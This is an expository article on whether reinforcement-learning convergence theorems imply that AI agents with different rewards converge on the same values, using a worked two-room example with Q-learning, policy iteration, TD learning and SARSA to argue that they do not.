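# Convergence of reinforcement-learning algorithms and convergence of values across agents

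## What the inference claims and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Mathematicians have proved convergence theorems for several standard algorithms. These theorems show that, under stated conditions, the agent's estimates get arbitrarily close to the correct ones as its experience grows.

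A reader of these theorems might draw a much larger conclusion from them, namely that capable AI agents, whoever builds them and whatever they want at the start, will end up wanting the same things. In steps, the inference runs:

1. Learning algorithms provably converge: with enough experience, a learner arrives at the right answer.
2. Advanced AI agents are learners.
3. Therefore advanced AI agents will converge on the same values.

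Step 1 is a mathematical claim, and it is true once its conditions are stated. Step 2 fairly describes how developers make today's most capable systems, although the theorems cover much simpler learners. If there is a problem, it is in the inference from these steps to the conclusion.

The conclusion, step 3, is also strong, because it allows only one set of values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* discusses a milder thesis called "convergence", on which "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals". It finds even this stronger than necessary, since a critic can reject the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, without holding that only a handful of goals are possible.

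### Who argues this way

The closest example in ordinary debate is a comment in an online forum thread about whether developers should fill training data with stories of well-behaved AI. The commenter suggests that all sufficiently superintelligent systems would surely converge on certain values instead of staying biased towards their initial training data. The commenter reasons that as a system acts in the world and builds its own models of it, the stories its makers gave it become an ever smaller share of what it has learned from. The commenter has in mind fast feedback, the kind that would let a general AI with a robot arm and a bat teach itself to hit a baseball.

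Later in the exchange, the commenter adds the assumption that such systems can rewrite their own goals, and infers that their final goals would come to resemble the intermediate aims that many agents find useful. Another participant replies that an agent that wants paperclips would judge a plan to become a stamp collector by how many paperclips it yields, and would reject it in all but contrived cases. Neither of them mentions a theorem. The original comment rests on an intuition about feedback. Feedback clearly corrects a batter's swing, but the dispute is over whether it also corrects what the batter wants.

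One published paper, *From computational ethics to morality* (2023), cites the theorems. In it, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho model a human being as a reinforcement learner and an ethical guideline as a rule for what to do in each situation. They rely on three results. The first is that some fixed rule for acting is optimal when there are finitely many situations and actions and the rewards are finite. The second is Watkins and Dayan's 1992 theorem that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation, converges on the correct estimates. The third is the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust a rule so that it earns more reward. From these results they conclude that an objective ethic exists and that human beings can follow it and learn it through experience.

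This comes close to the inference, but the learners are people, and the two authors never predict that AI agents will come to agree. They also make the ethic depend on the reward. On their account, differences in reward are enough to explain moral relativism, the view that moral truths vary with the person or the culture. A reward that counts all of humanity gives utilitarianism, and one that counts only the individual gives ethical egoism. They arrive at a single objective policy by proposing survival as the reward, with the survival of humanity at the top level. Their single ethic therefore comes from choosing one reward for everybody, not from the learning theorem.

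Other writers expect values to converge for reasons that do not involve learning theorems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues on Darwinian grounds that, among agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete, goals whose pursuit involves intelligence, open options and a better model of the world have a systematic advantage. Some goals would then become common because the agents that have them outlast the rest, even if no agent changes what it wants. The essay predicts that the end point, if there is one, will be neither human morality nor paperclip maximization.

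A reader commenting on *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* argues from the environment instead, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma as an example. In this repeated game, each of two players gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. The reader suggests that cooperation would be a convergent value for agents that know nothing but this game. That may be so, but two players can cooperate only because it earns each of them points, in which case they share a method but not an aim. Some philosophers expect agreement to come from reflection, and their argument also needs no result about algorithms.

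The full inference, from the convergence theorems to shared values among AI agents, is a reconstruction. The forum commenter reaches the conclusion without the theorems, and Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho use the theorems to draw a conclusion about human ethics. The reconstruction is worth examining because each half has defenders and the words "converge" and "value" appear in both.

### The two-room world

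The theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

The **states** are the situations the agent can be in, which here are room L and room R. The **actions** are "stay" and "switch". The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. In the two-room world they are all 0 or 1, since "stay" always leaves the agent where it is and "switch" always takes it to the other room.

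The **reward function**, R, is the rule that assigns a number to each step. Two agents, A and B, are in separate copies of this world and never interact. A gets 1 for each step that ends in room R, B gets 1 for each step that ends in room L, and every other step gives 0.

| Step | Reward to A | Reward to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 1 |
| Switch from L to R | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 0 |
| Switch from R to L | 0 | 1 |

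A and B differ only in their rewards, and have the same rooms, actions, laws of movement and discount.

The **discount factor**, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, as here, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its face value and a reward ten steps later for about 0.35. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. An agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has a total of

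$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10,$$

and no agent in the two-room world can do better than 10.

A **policy**, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It may involve chance, but the simple policies of the two-room world do not, and there are four of them: always stay, always switch, make for L and remain there, or make for R and remain there. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. For any given policy, the **value function** V records that sum for each starting state:

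$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

The value of state s under policy π is the average total reward from starting in s and following π forever, with each reward discounted by how late it comes. The average is taken over any randomness involved. The value depends on the policy as well as on the reward, as two of the four policies show.

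| Policy | A, starting in L | A, starting in R | B, starting in L | B, starting in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.26 |

In the second row, A always switches. If it starts in L, it gets 1 on the first step, 0 on the second, 1 on the third and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. If it starts in R, it gets the same sequence one step later, so the total is 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74.

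A second form of the value function, **Q**, also depends on the first action. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose A is in room L and its policy is always to stay. V for room L is then 0, but Q for "switch" in room L is 10, because a single switch brings A to room R, where staying gives a reward of 1 at every further step. Comparisons like this one let a learner improve its policy. The convergence theorem for Q-learning concerns the Q of the best possible policy, written Q*.

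### Two senses of "value" and two of "converge"

All of these values are predictions of how much reward will follow from a state or an action, and further experience can show them to be wrong. The word "value" has a different meaning in ethics and ordinary speech. When people say that someone values friendship, they usually mean that she wants it. If friendship is a **terminal value** for her, she wants it for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

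In the two-room world, the two senses of "value" rank the rooms differently. Suppose A wants to end its steps in R for its own sake. Under the policy "always switch", A's value function still gives room L the higher number, 5.26 against 4.74, because the next step from L leads to R. These numbers forecast reward correctly, but they would put the rooms in the wrong order if read as a statement of what A wants. Evidence can also correct a forecast. If A's estimate for room L stood at 3, a long enough run of steps under that policy would push it towards 5.26. A's liking for room R is not a prediction, so no sequence of rewards can refute it in the same way. Some philosophers hold that wants can be mistaken too, but they don't mean that a want can wrongly forecast reward.

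The stipulation simplifies by equating what A wants with what the reward function rewards. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho quote the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, which would support this step in general. It is a hypothesis about minds, and none of the convergence theorems depends on it. What a trained system pursues is usually called its learned goal, and in practice this may differ from the reward that shaped it.

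"Converge" also has two senses. In the theorems, it refers to **algorithmic convergence**, in which the reward function stays fixed and the distance between one learner's estimates and the correct answer for that function shrinks towards zero over time. In debates about ethics, it describes many agents in relation to one another. *Convergence and Compromise*, for example, asks whether people will come to share a motivation to promote the good, whatever the good turns out to be. The essay rejects current moral agreement and past moral progress as grounds for optimism, and argues against expecting such convergence even under reasonably good conditions. Step 3 of the inference requires **value convergence across agents**, which is the second sense applied to terminal values, in which agents that start with different terminal values end with the same ones.

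The two senses are linked: algorithmic convergence brings learners together when they have the same limit. Suppose two learners both approach a limit, x. The distance between them can never exceed the sum of their distances to x, so as those distances shrink to zero, the learners also approach each other. Learners with different limits can each converge and still end up far apart. Someone who draws the inference therefore has to show whether A and B share a limit, and whether it would be a limit of forecasts or of wants.

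### Three faults the inference might commit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* trace the term **category mistake** to *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his best-known illustration, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, a visitor tours a university's libraries, laboratories and other buildings, then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. To call the inference a category mistake is to say that someone who draws it treats an agent's aims as one more thing for the agent to estimate, with a correct answer out in the world, like where a door leads.

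The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains that the term "category mistake" has no agreed definition. Most of the modern discussion concerns sentences that are obviously odd, such as "The number two is blue", and "The agents' values will converge" is not odd in that way. Ryle applied the term more broadly, to the whole theory that the mind is a non-physical thing, and according to the entry it is unclear how that use relates to the plain cases. A critic who calls the inference a category mistake would have to follow the broader use and argue that aims and estimates belong to different categories, since the label alone does not establish this.

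An **equivocation** is an argument that uses one word in two senses and is convincing only if the reader does not notice the change. An example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." The inference would equivocate if "values" meant forecasts in its first step and things wanted for their own sake in its conclusion.

A **quantifier shift** changes the order of "every" and "some". Every child has a mother, but it does not follow that some one woman is the mother of every child. In the case of learning, the true statement would be that each reward function has a limit on which the learner settles, and the false step would lead from there to one limit for all reward functions. In symbols, with L(R, x) for "learning under reward function R leads to x", the step goes from

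$$\forall R\, \exists x\; L(R, x) \quad\text{to}\quad \exists x\, \forall R\; L(R, x).$$

The second formula implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

The last two faults are independent. Someone could use "value" to mean forecasts throughout and still wrongly infer from "every learner's forecasts settle" that "all learners' forecasts settle in the same place". They could also avoid that shift by adding a premise, such as that one reward function governs every advanced agent. The argument would then depend on whether that premise is true, and on whether agents that share a reward function must also want the same things.

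## Q-learning: one theorem applied to two agents with opposite rewards

One of the three results that Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho use to argue for an objective ethic is about Q-learning. Christopher Watkins described the algorithm in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that it converges. The two-room world is small enough to run the algorithm by hand, once with A's rewards and once with B's, and see whether the two learners converge to the same limit.

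### The update rule

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for every pair of a state and an action. Each number estimates the matching entry of Q*, the Q of the best possible policy. The learner starts without knowing the reward function or the transition probabilities, and it never builds a map of its surroundings. It takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, arrives in some state s′, and changes one entry of the table:

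$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The square bracket holds a new estimate of the entry, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that currently has the highest value in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose A and B both start with every table entry at 0 and use a step size of 0.5. Each switches from L to R. A receives 1, so its entry for switching in L rises to 0.5. B receives 0, so its entry stays at 0. Their estimates differ after one step, even though they started with the same table and made the same move.

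### What the theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan prove convergence under these conditions:

- The world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the average reward depends only on the present state and action.
- The discount factor is below 1, and no reward is larger than some fixed size.
- The agent keeps its estimates in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each pair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
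- For each pair, the step sizes are below 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

If α with index i stands for the step size on the i-th try of action a in state s, the last condition reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(s,a)^2 < \infty .$$

Under these conditions, every entry Q(s, a) tends to Q*(s, a) with probability 1. Exceptions are conceivable, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but their total probability is zero.

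Watkins and Dayan consider endless trials the most important condition and concede that it may seem strong. A simple case shows why they need it. Suppose A starts in L with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest entry, and stays put when there is a tie. Staying earns 0 and leads back to L, where the best entry is still 0, so the tie never breaks. A therefore stays in L and never tries the move that would earn a reward. Notes from Stanford on a related algorithm give a similar example with a single state and two actions.

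Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the learner can move any distance from a bad starting estimate. If the step sizes were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, they would sum to only 1, and each entry would permanently keep about 29% of its weight on the starting estimate. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for chance variation in the rewards and transitions to average out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meets both requirements.

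Q* is unique, but Watkins and Dayan point out that there may be more than one optimal policy. If an agent gets 1 for every step, wherever the step ends, all four entries of its Q* are 10 and every policy is optimal, so two such agents could have identical tables and behave differently for ever. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) does derive a guarantee about the policy's quality from the convergence of Q-learning: the greedy policy, which picks the highest entry in each state, becomes optimal in the limit.

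Watkins and Dayan also warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the agent stores its estimates in something other than a look-up table. Some of their other conditions are easier to relax. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, allows rewards without a fixed bound, provided that their variance is finite, and lets the agent choose what to try next based on past experience. According to Tsitsiklis, the 1992 proof excludes such exploration because it implicitly treats the schedule of updates as fixed in advance. Both proofs require the average reward for a given state and action to stay the same as the agent learns.

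### Why the estimates settle

If the agent knew the reward function and the transition probabilities, it could replace every entry at once with its exact expected value:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman optimality update, and Q* is the only table that it leaves unchanged. Take two tables, Q and Q′, whose entries differ by at most d, and apply the update to both. The term R(s, a) appears in both results, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For any next state, the largest entry in one table is within d of the largest entry in the other, and averaging over next states cannot widen that gap. Multiplying by γ then leaves a difference of at most γd:

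$$\max_{s,a}\left|(TQ)(s,a) - (TQ')(s,a)\right| \;\le\; \gamma\, \max_{s,a}\left|Q(s,a) - Q'(s,a)\right|.$$

An update with this property is a **contraction**. With γ = 0.9, each update shrinks the gap between any two tables by at least a tenth, and so also the gap between any table and Q*. Repeating the update therefore converges to Q* from any starting table. The argument holds only if both tables are updated with the same reward function, because otherwise R would not cancel.

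A real Q-learner sees one reward and one next state at a time, not the average over all possible ones. Tsitsiklis treats its update as the exact update plus random noise that averages zero. A chapter of online notes, also titled *Q-Learning* and last updated in 2025, uses this idea to split the learner's error into two parts. The first part collects the noise, which the shrinking step sizes average away. The second contracts as above, apart from a disturbance from the first part that goes to zero, so it goes to zero too. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a complete proof for students that relies on only one outside result.

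Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof instead uses an imaginary card game. After each step, the learner writes the state, action, reward, next state and step size on a card and puts it on top of a deck. The bottom card holds the starting estimates. To take action a in state s, a player searches down the deck for the first card that records that action in that state, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards beneath. On tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. A player who reaches the bottom collects the starting estimate, and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan show that the best expected scores in this game are exactly the current entries of the Q-table. They also show that as the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition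 probabilities approach those of the real world, so the table approaches Q*.

The game also shows why a difference in rewards between learners can last while a difference in starting estimates fades. The starting estimates are all on the bottom card, and the chance of reaching it within any fixed number of moves falls towards zero as the deck grows. Each of the other cards has a reward on it. If A and B make the same moves, their decks record the same rooms and actions, but every card with a 1 in A's deck has a 0 in B's, and vice versa.

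### Opposite rewards, sweep by sweep

The two-room world is deterministic, so A and B can use the exact update, which is equivalent to a step size of 1. In a full sweep, each agent recalculates all four entries from its previous table. Wu (2023) presents this procedure as Q-value iteration. It can start from any table, and here both agents start from zeros.

| Sweeps | A: (L, switch), (R, stay) | A: (L, stay), (R, switch) | B: (L, switch), (R, stay) | B: (L, stay), (R, switch) |
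|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 | 5.51 | 6.51 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 8.9997 | 8.9997 | 9.9997 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

After the first sweep, A's best entry in each room is 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. In the second sweep, a step that ends in R gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and a step that ends in L gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. The limits follow the same pattern, since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10 and 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. A's entry for staying in L is 9 because A loses only one reward by staying and can switch to R on the next step.

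The two tables start identical, and from the first sweep on they differ by exactly 1 in every entry. If each agent takes the action with the highest entry in each state, A goes to R and B goes to L, and each stays where it arrives.

The two agents' state values do agree. The value V* of a room is its highest Q* entry, which is 10 for both agents in both rooms, and the highest entries match at every earlier sweep too. Someone who compared only these numbers could equivocate on "value" and report that the agents' values had been equal all along. Both agents correctly forecast the same amount of reward, but A can collect it only by spending its time in R, and B only by spending its time in L.

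A step size of 1 at every sweep breaks the theorem's condition on the squares of the step sizes. The sweeps still converge because the exact update has no noise to average out. The theorem's conditions can be met if both agents repeat a fixed round of four moves: stay in L, switch to R, stay in R, switch back to L. Each round tries all four state-action pairs once. The step size is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Every condition of the 1992 theorem then holds for A and B, even on Tsitsiklis's strict reading, since the schedule is fixed in advance. Their tables converge to the limits in the last row above. The agents always visit the same rooms in the same order, so their experience differs only in the rewards.

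The theorem does not guarantee any speed of convergence. With these step sizes, A's entry for staying in R is only about 7.4 after a million rounds, and it needs more than 10²⁰ rounds to come within 0.1 of its limit of 10. If the step size in round i is 1/(i + 1)^0.7 instead, which also meets both conditions, the entry is within a millionth of 10 after a million rounds. The choice of step sizes greatly affects how long learning takes but does not change the limit. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes the related weakness that, as the future counts for more, classical Q-learning compares badly with methods that plan using a model of the world.

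### What learning erases and what it keeps

The inference from convergence theorems to shared values is partly right, because two agents that differ only in their starting tables converge to the same values. If both have A's rewards, but one starts with 0 in every entry and the other with 100, each sweep multiplies the gap between their tables by 0.9.

| Sweeps | Gap between two A-agents that start 100 apart | Gap between A and B, which start identical |
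|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 1 |
| 44 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 1 |

By the contraction inequality, any two A-agents whose tables start at most 100 apart are at most 100 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ < 0.003 apart after 100 sweeps. From the 44th sweep on, they are closer to each other than A is to B, even though A and B began with identical tables, because learning removes the effect of different starting estimates but not of different rewards.

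The forum commenter's intuition that early training data counts for less and less is correct for an agent's starting estimates. But the commenter drew a conclusion about final goals, and in the theorem an agent's goals come from its reward function, not from those estimates.

Suppose A completes 100 sweeps, and then someone replaces its reward function with B's. After one more sweep, A's entries for staying in L and for switching from R are 9.9998, and the other two are 8.9998, all within 0.0003 of B's limit. That single sweep reverses the ranking of the actions, but the estimate that about 10 is available from either room still holds because it is true under both reward functions.

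Even after a hundred sweeps of learning, the agent's preference for room R lasted only as long as the reward function that produced it. This shows that an agent's ranking of actions can change completely, but it does not support the inference, because the change came from outside the learning process. Under the theorem, no amount of experience with A's rewards would have produced that change.

### How far apart the limits can be

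The contraction argument also yields a general bound for agents with different rewards. Let D be the largest difference between the two agents' average rewards for any state and action, and let d be the largest difference between their limits, Q*_A and Q*_B. The agents share the same transitions and discount. When the update is applied to each limit, the rewards no longer cancel and can add up to D to the difference, while the discounted part adds at most γd. Because the update leaves each limit unchanged,

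$$d \le D + \gamma d, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d \le \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

For A and B, D is 1 and γ is 0.9, so their limits can be at most 10 apart, and they are actually 1 apart. Other pairs of agents reach the bound. For example, an agent C that gets 1 more reward than A at every step has limits of 20 and 19 where A has 10 and 9, a distance of 10.

A lemma in Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof gives a similar bound. It shows that over a fixed number of steps, close rewards and close transition probabilities give close values, and they use it to compare the card game with the real world. Both results give the inference some support. If all advanced agents had nearly the same reward function and faced the same decision problem, their forecasts would end up nearly the same. But both results assume that the rewards are similar, so that would have to be shown separately.

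There is also a limit in the other direction. Rearranging the equation for Q* gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Anyone who knows the limiting table, the transition probabilities and the discount can therefore work out the average reward for each state and action. If two learners in the same world with the same discount had the same limit, the equation would give them the same rewards. Applying it to two agents shows that D is at most (1 + γ)d, and with the earlier bound this gives

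$$\frac{D}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The limits of A and B must therefore differ by between about 0.53 and 10. In tabular Q-learning, each reward function has a limit, but no two reward functions with different averages share one in the same world. The quantifier shift from "each learner reaches a table" to "all learners reach the same table" thus leads to a false conclusion, and a longer run would not make it true.

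The size of the gap between two agents' tables doesn't reliably show whether they want the same thing. C's table is 10 away from A's, yet C takes the same actions as A, because an equal bonus on every step doesn't change which action is best. B's table is only 1 away from A's, but B goes to the opposite room. If one agent gets 0.51 for each step that ends in R and 0.49 for each step that ends in L, and another gets the reverse, their limits are 5.10 and 5.08 in opposite places. These tables differ by only 0.02, and the agents still settle in different rooms.

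### A proof checked by computer

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, November 2025) uses Lean 4, a system in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, to prove that Q-learning converges. A 2026 version is in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. Zhang formalized the proof partly because convergence proofs are delicate and reviewers miss mistakes in them. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper on a different reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to the paper's own erratum.

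The project contains about 10,000 lines of Lean. Its *RL Theory in Lean* page lists two versions of the Q-learning theorem, one for independent samples and one for an agent that learns as it moves from state to state. In the second version, the agent explores with a fixed policy. Under that policy, it must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, and its visits must not follow a fixed repeating cycle. A and B meet this condition if they flip a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or switch. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, where ν lies strictly between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit comes from the proof technique.

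Zhang's proof also relies on contraction. The Bellman update contracts the largest gap between entries, which is hard to handle with standard methods because it does not vary smoothly. Zhang instead measures the distance to the limit with a p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of all the gaps. For large p, this is close to the largest gap, but it is smooth enough for the proof. How large p must be depends on the number of entries and the strength of the contraction. In the two-room world with coin-flip exploration, any p of at least 55 is enough. The proof then shows that the squared distance shrinks on average, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the steps get smaller, and concludes that the distance goes to zero with probability 1.

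The formal statement describes the learning problem with a record named `spec`. One of its hypotheses is that running Q-learning on `spec` produces the sequence of tables `q`, and it concludes that these tables converge to `spec.optimal_q`, the optimal table for the same `spec`. Zhang defines the optimal table through the Bellman update, whose first term is the reward r(s, a). The limit therefore depends on the reward function, which `spec` has to fix before learning begins. In the companion theorem on temporal-difference learning, the reward appears explicitly as `spec.r`. TorchLean's *Finite Stochastic Discounted MDPs*, part of another Lean library, also makes the reward a component of the MDP, alongside the transition probabilities.

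A user who applies Zhang's theorem to A and B has to fill in two records, one with each reward function, and gets two limits. A formal statement of "A and B converge on the same table" would need two records in its hypotheses and one limit in its conclusion. Nobody could prove that statement, because the two-room world is a counterexample.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but, as Zhang explains, human experts have to judge whether that statement captures what people mean by it. A reader who took `spec.optimal_q` to mean the right values for every agent would be misreading a correct theorem, and no proof checker would flag the error.

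## Policy iteration and temporal-difference learning: what each converges to

Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, a Q-learner's table converges to the values of an optimal policy for its reward function. Other standard algorithms also have convergence theorems, but they converge to different kinds of things. Policy iteration ends at a policy, while temporal-difference learning converges to a forecast of the rewards from a fixed policy. If it uses function approximation, it can converge only to a forecast that the approximation can represent. Anyone relying on the claim that a learner converges to the right answer therefore has to check which of these limits the theorem covers.

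### Policy iteration

Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, credit policy iteration to Howard (1960). The algorithm needs the reward function and the transition probabilities from the start, so it calculates a policy instead of learning one from experience. It begins with any policy π that picks one action in each state, and repeats two steps:

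1. **Evaluation.** Find the value of every state under π by solving one linear equation per state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

2. **Improvement.** Use these values to work out Q for every action. Wherever some action has a higher Q than the one π takes, change to the best action. If no state needs a change, stop.

Evaluation is the step that takes the most computation because, as Mustafin and colleagues point out, it means inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as there are states. In the two-room world, it takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose A and B both start with the policy "always stay". Room R is then worth 10 to A and 0 to B, and room L is worth 0 to A and 10 to B.

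| First action, then always stay | Q for A | Q for B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 10 |
| Switch from L to R | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in R | 10 | 0 |
| Switch from R to L | 0 | 10 |

A changes its action in L, so it now goes to R and stays there, while B changes its action in R, so it now goes to L and stays there. The two agents agreed on what to do in each room before this improvement, and now they disagree in each. On the next evaluation, each agent finds that its new policy is worth 10 from either room and that any deviation is worth only 9, so policy iteration stops for both.

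The starting policy doesn't affect where A and B stop. If A starts with "always switch", it changes its action in R. If it starts with B's best policy, which earns it nothing, it changes its action in both rooms. From any of the four policies, A reaches "go to R and stay there" after at most one improvement, and B reaches "go to L and stay there" just as fast.

In larger worlds the algorithm may need many improvements, but it always stops. Suppose the new policy π′ takes, in every state, an action whose Q under π is at least as high as the value of π there. Then following π′ for one step and π afterwards is at least as good as following π throughout. The same comparison at the next step shows that two steps of π′ are at least as good as one, and so on without end. If T with superscript π′ stands for one exact update under π′, the argument is

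$$V^{\pi} \le T^{\pi'}V^{\pi} \le (T^{\pi'})^2 V^{\pi} \le \dots \to V^{\pi'}.$$

The algorithm changes an action only for a strictly better one, so the new policy is also strictly better in at least one state. No policy can therefore repeat. With m actions in each of n states, there are only mⁿ policies that pick one action per state (four in the two-room world), so the improvements must eventually end.

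When policy iteration stops changing the policy, no single change of action helps in any state. The value of each state then equals its highest Q-value. This is the equation that defines Q*, and by the contraction argument it has only one solution, so the last policy is optimal. Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, likewise state that a policy is optimal if it always picks the best action according to its own Q.

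In this proof, "better" always means better under one reward function. The change that raises A's value for room L from 0 to 10 would lower B's from 10 to 0. We can use the proof to rank policies for A and, separately, for B, but none of its steps compares the two rankings.

### Temporal-difference prediction

Policy iteration evaluates a policy exactly, from a full description of the world. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton proposed in 1988, estimates the same values from experience. The simplest version, TD(0), follows a fixed policy and keeps one number for each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

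$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate for s and a new one that uses the reward just received. Suppose A starts with all estimates at zero, uses a step size of 0.5 and flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stay or switch. It switches from L to R and receives 1, so its estimate for L rises to 0.5. It then switches back and receives no reward, but its estimate for R still rises to 0.225 because the step led to L, which has an estimate of 0.5.

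If the learner keeps returning to every state and its step sizes meet the conditions already given for Q-learning, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the value of the policy being followed. For A and the coin-flip policy, that value is 5 in both rooms, since half of all steps end in R and 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An optimal policy would earn 10, but 5 is the correct estimate because the learner is predicting what the coin-flip policy will earn.

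Under "always stay", TD(0)'s value estimates converge to 10 in R and 0 in L. The learner must start some runs in L and others in R, because a run never leaves the room it began in. However long it runs, TD(0) will not find that switching from L is worthwhile, because it has no step that changes the policy.

B's values under the coin-flip policy are also 5 and 5. Two TD learners with opposite rewards therefore converge to the same values, just as A and B had the same V* but different Q*. A single policy improvement would give the agents different policies, since A's Q is 5.5 for a step that ends in R and 4.5 for a step that ends in L, and B's is the reverse.

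### SARSA and the price of exploring

SARSA uses temporal differences to improve a policy as well as to evaluate it. It is named after the inputs to each update: state, action, reward, next state, and next action.

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right].$$

Q-learning updates its estimate using the highest Q-value in the next state. SARSA instead uses the Q-value of a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action was exploratory. Its estimates therefore include the reward lost to exploration, and they can converge to Q* only if exploration becomes rare.

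In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove that SARSA's table converges to Q* and its behaviour to an optimal policy. Their conditions are largely those for Q-learning, including that the agent tries every action infinitely often. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest entry.

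An agent can keep experimenting forever and still take the best-looking action with a probability that approaches 1. On its n-th visit to a state, it can act at random with probability c/n, for some c between 0 and 1, and otherwise take the best-looking action. The probability of acting at random falls to zero, but the sum of c/n over infinitely many visits is infinite, which is enough to guarantee that the agent never stops experimenting.

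If exploration never fades, SARSA can still converge, but to values other than Q*. Singh and colleagues consider agents that choose by rank, giving the action with the highest estimated value one fixed probability, the next-highest another, and so on. They show that the table converges to the values of the best policy that explores in that way. Suppose A keeps taking the action with the higher estimate with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1 forever. Its entries tend to 9.1 and 8.1, whereas the entries of Q* are 10 and 9.

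In the two-room world, A still prefers R, but in other worlds the amount of exploration changes which action is best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which has two actions, l and r. Without exploration, r is worth 75.8 and l is worth 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, r is worth 58.6 and l is worth 58.8, because r too often leads to a heavily penalized mistake in the next state. Two SARSA learners with the same reward function could settle on opposite preferences between l and r because one explores more than the other.

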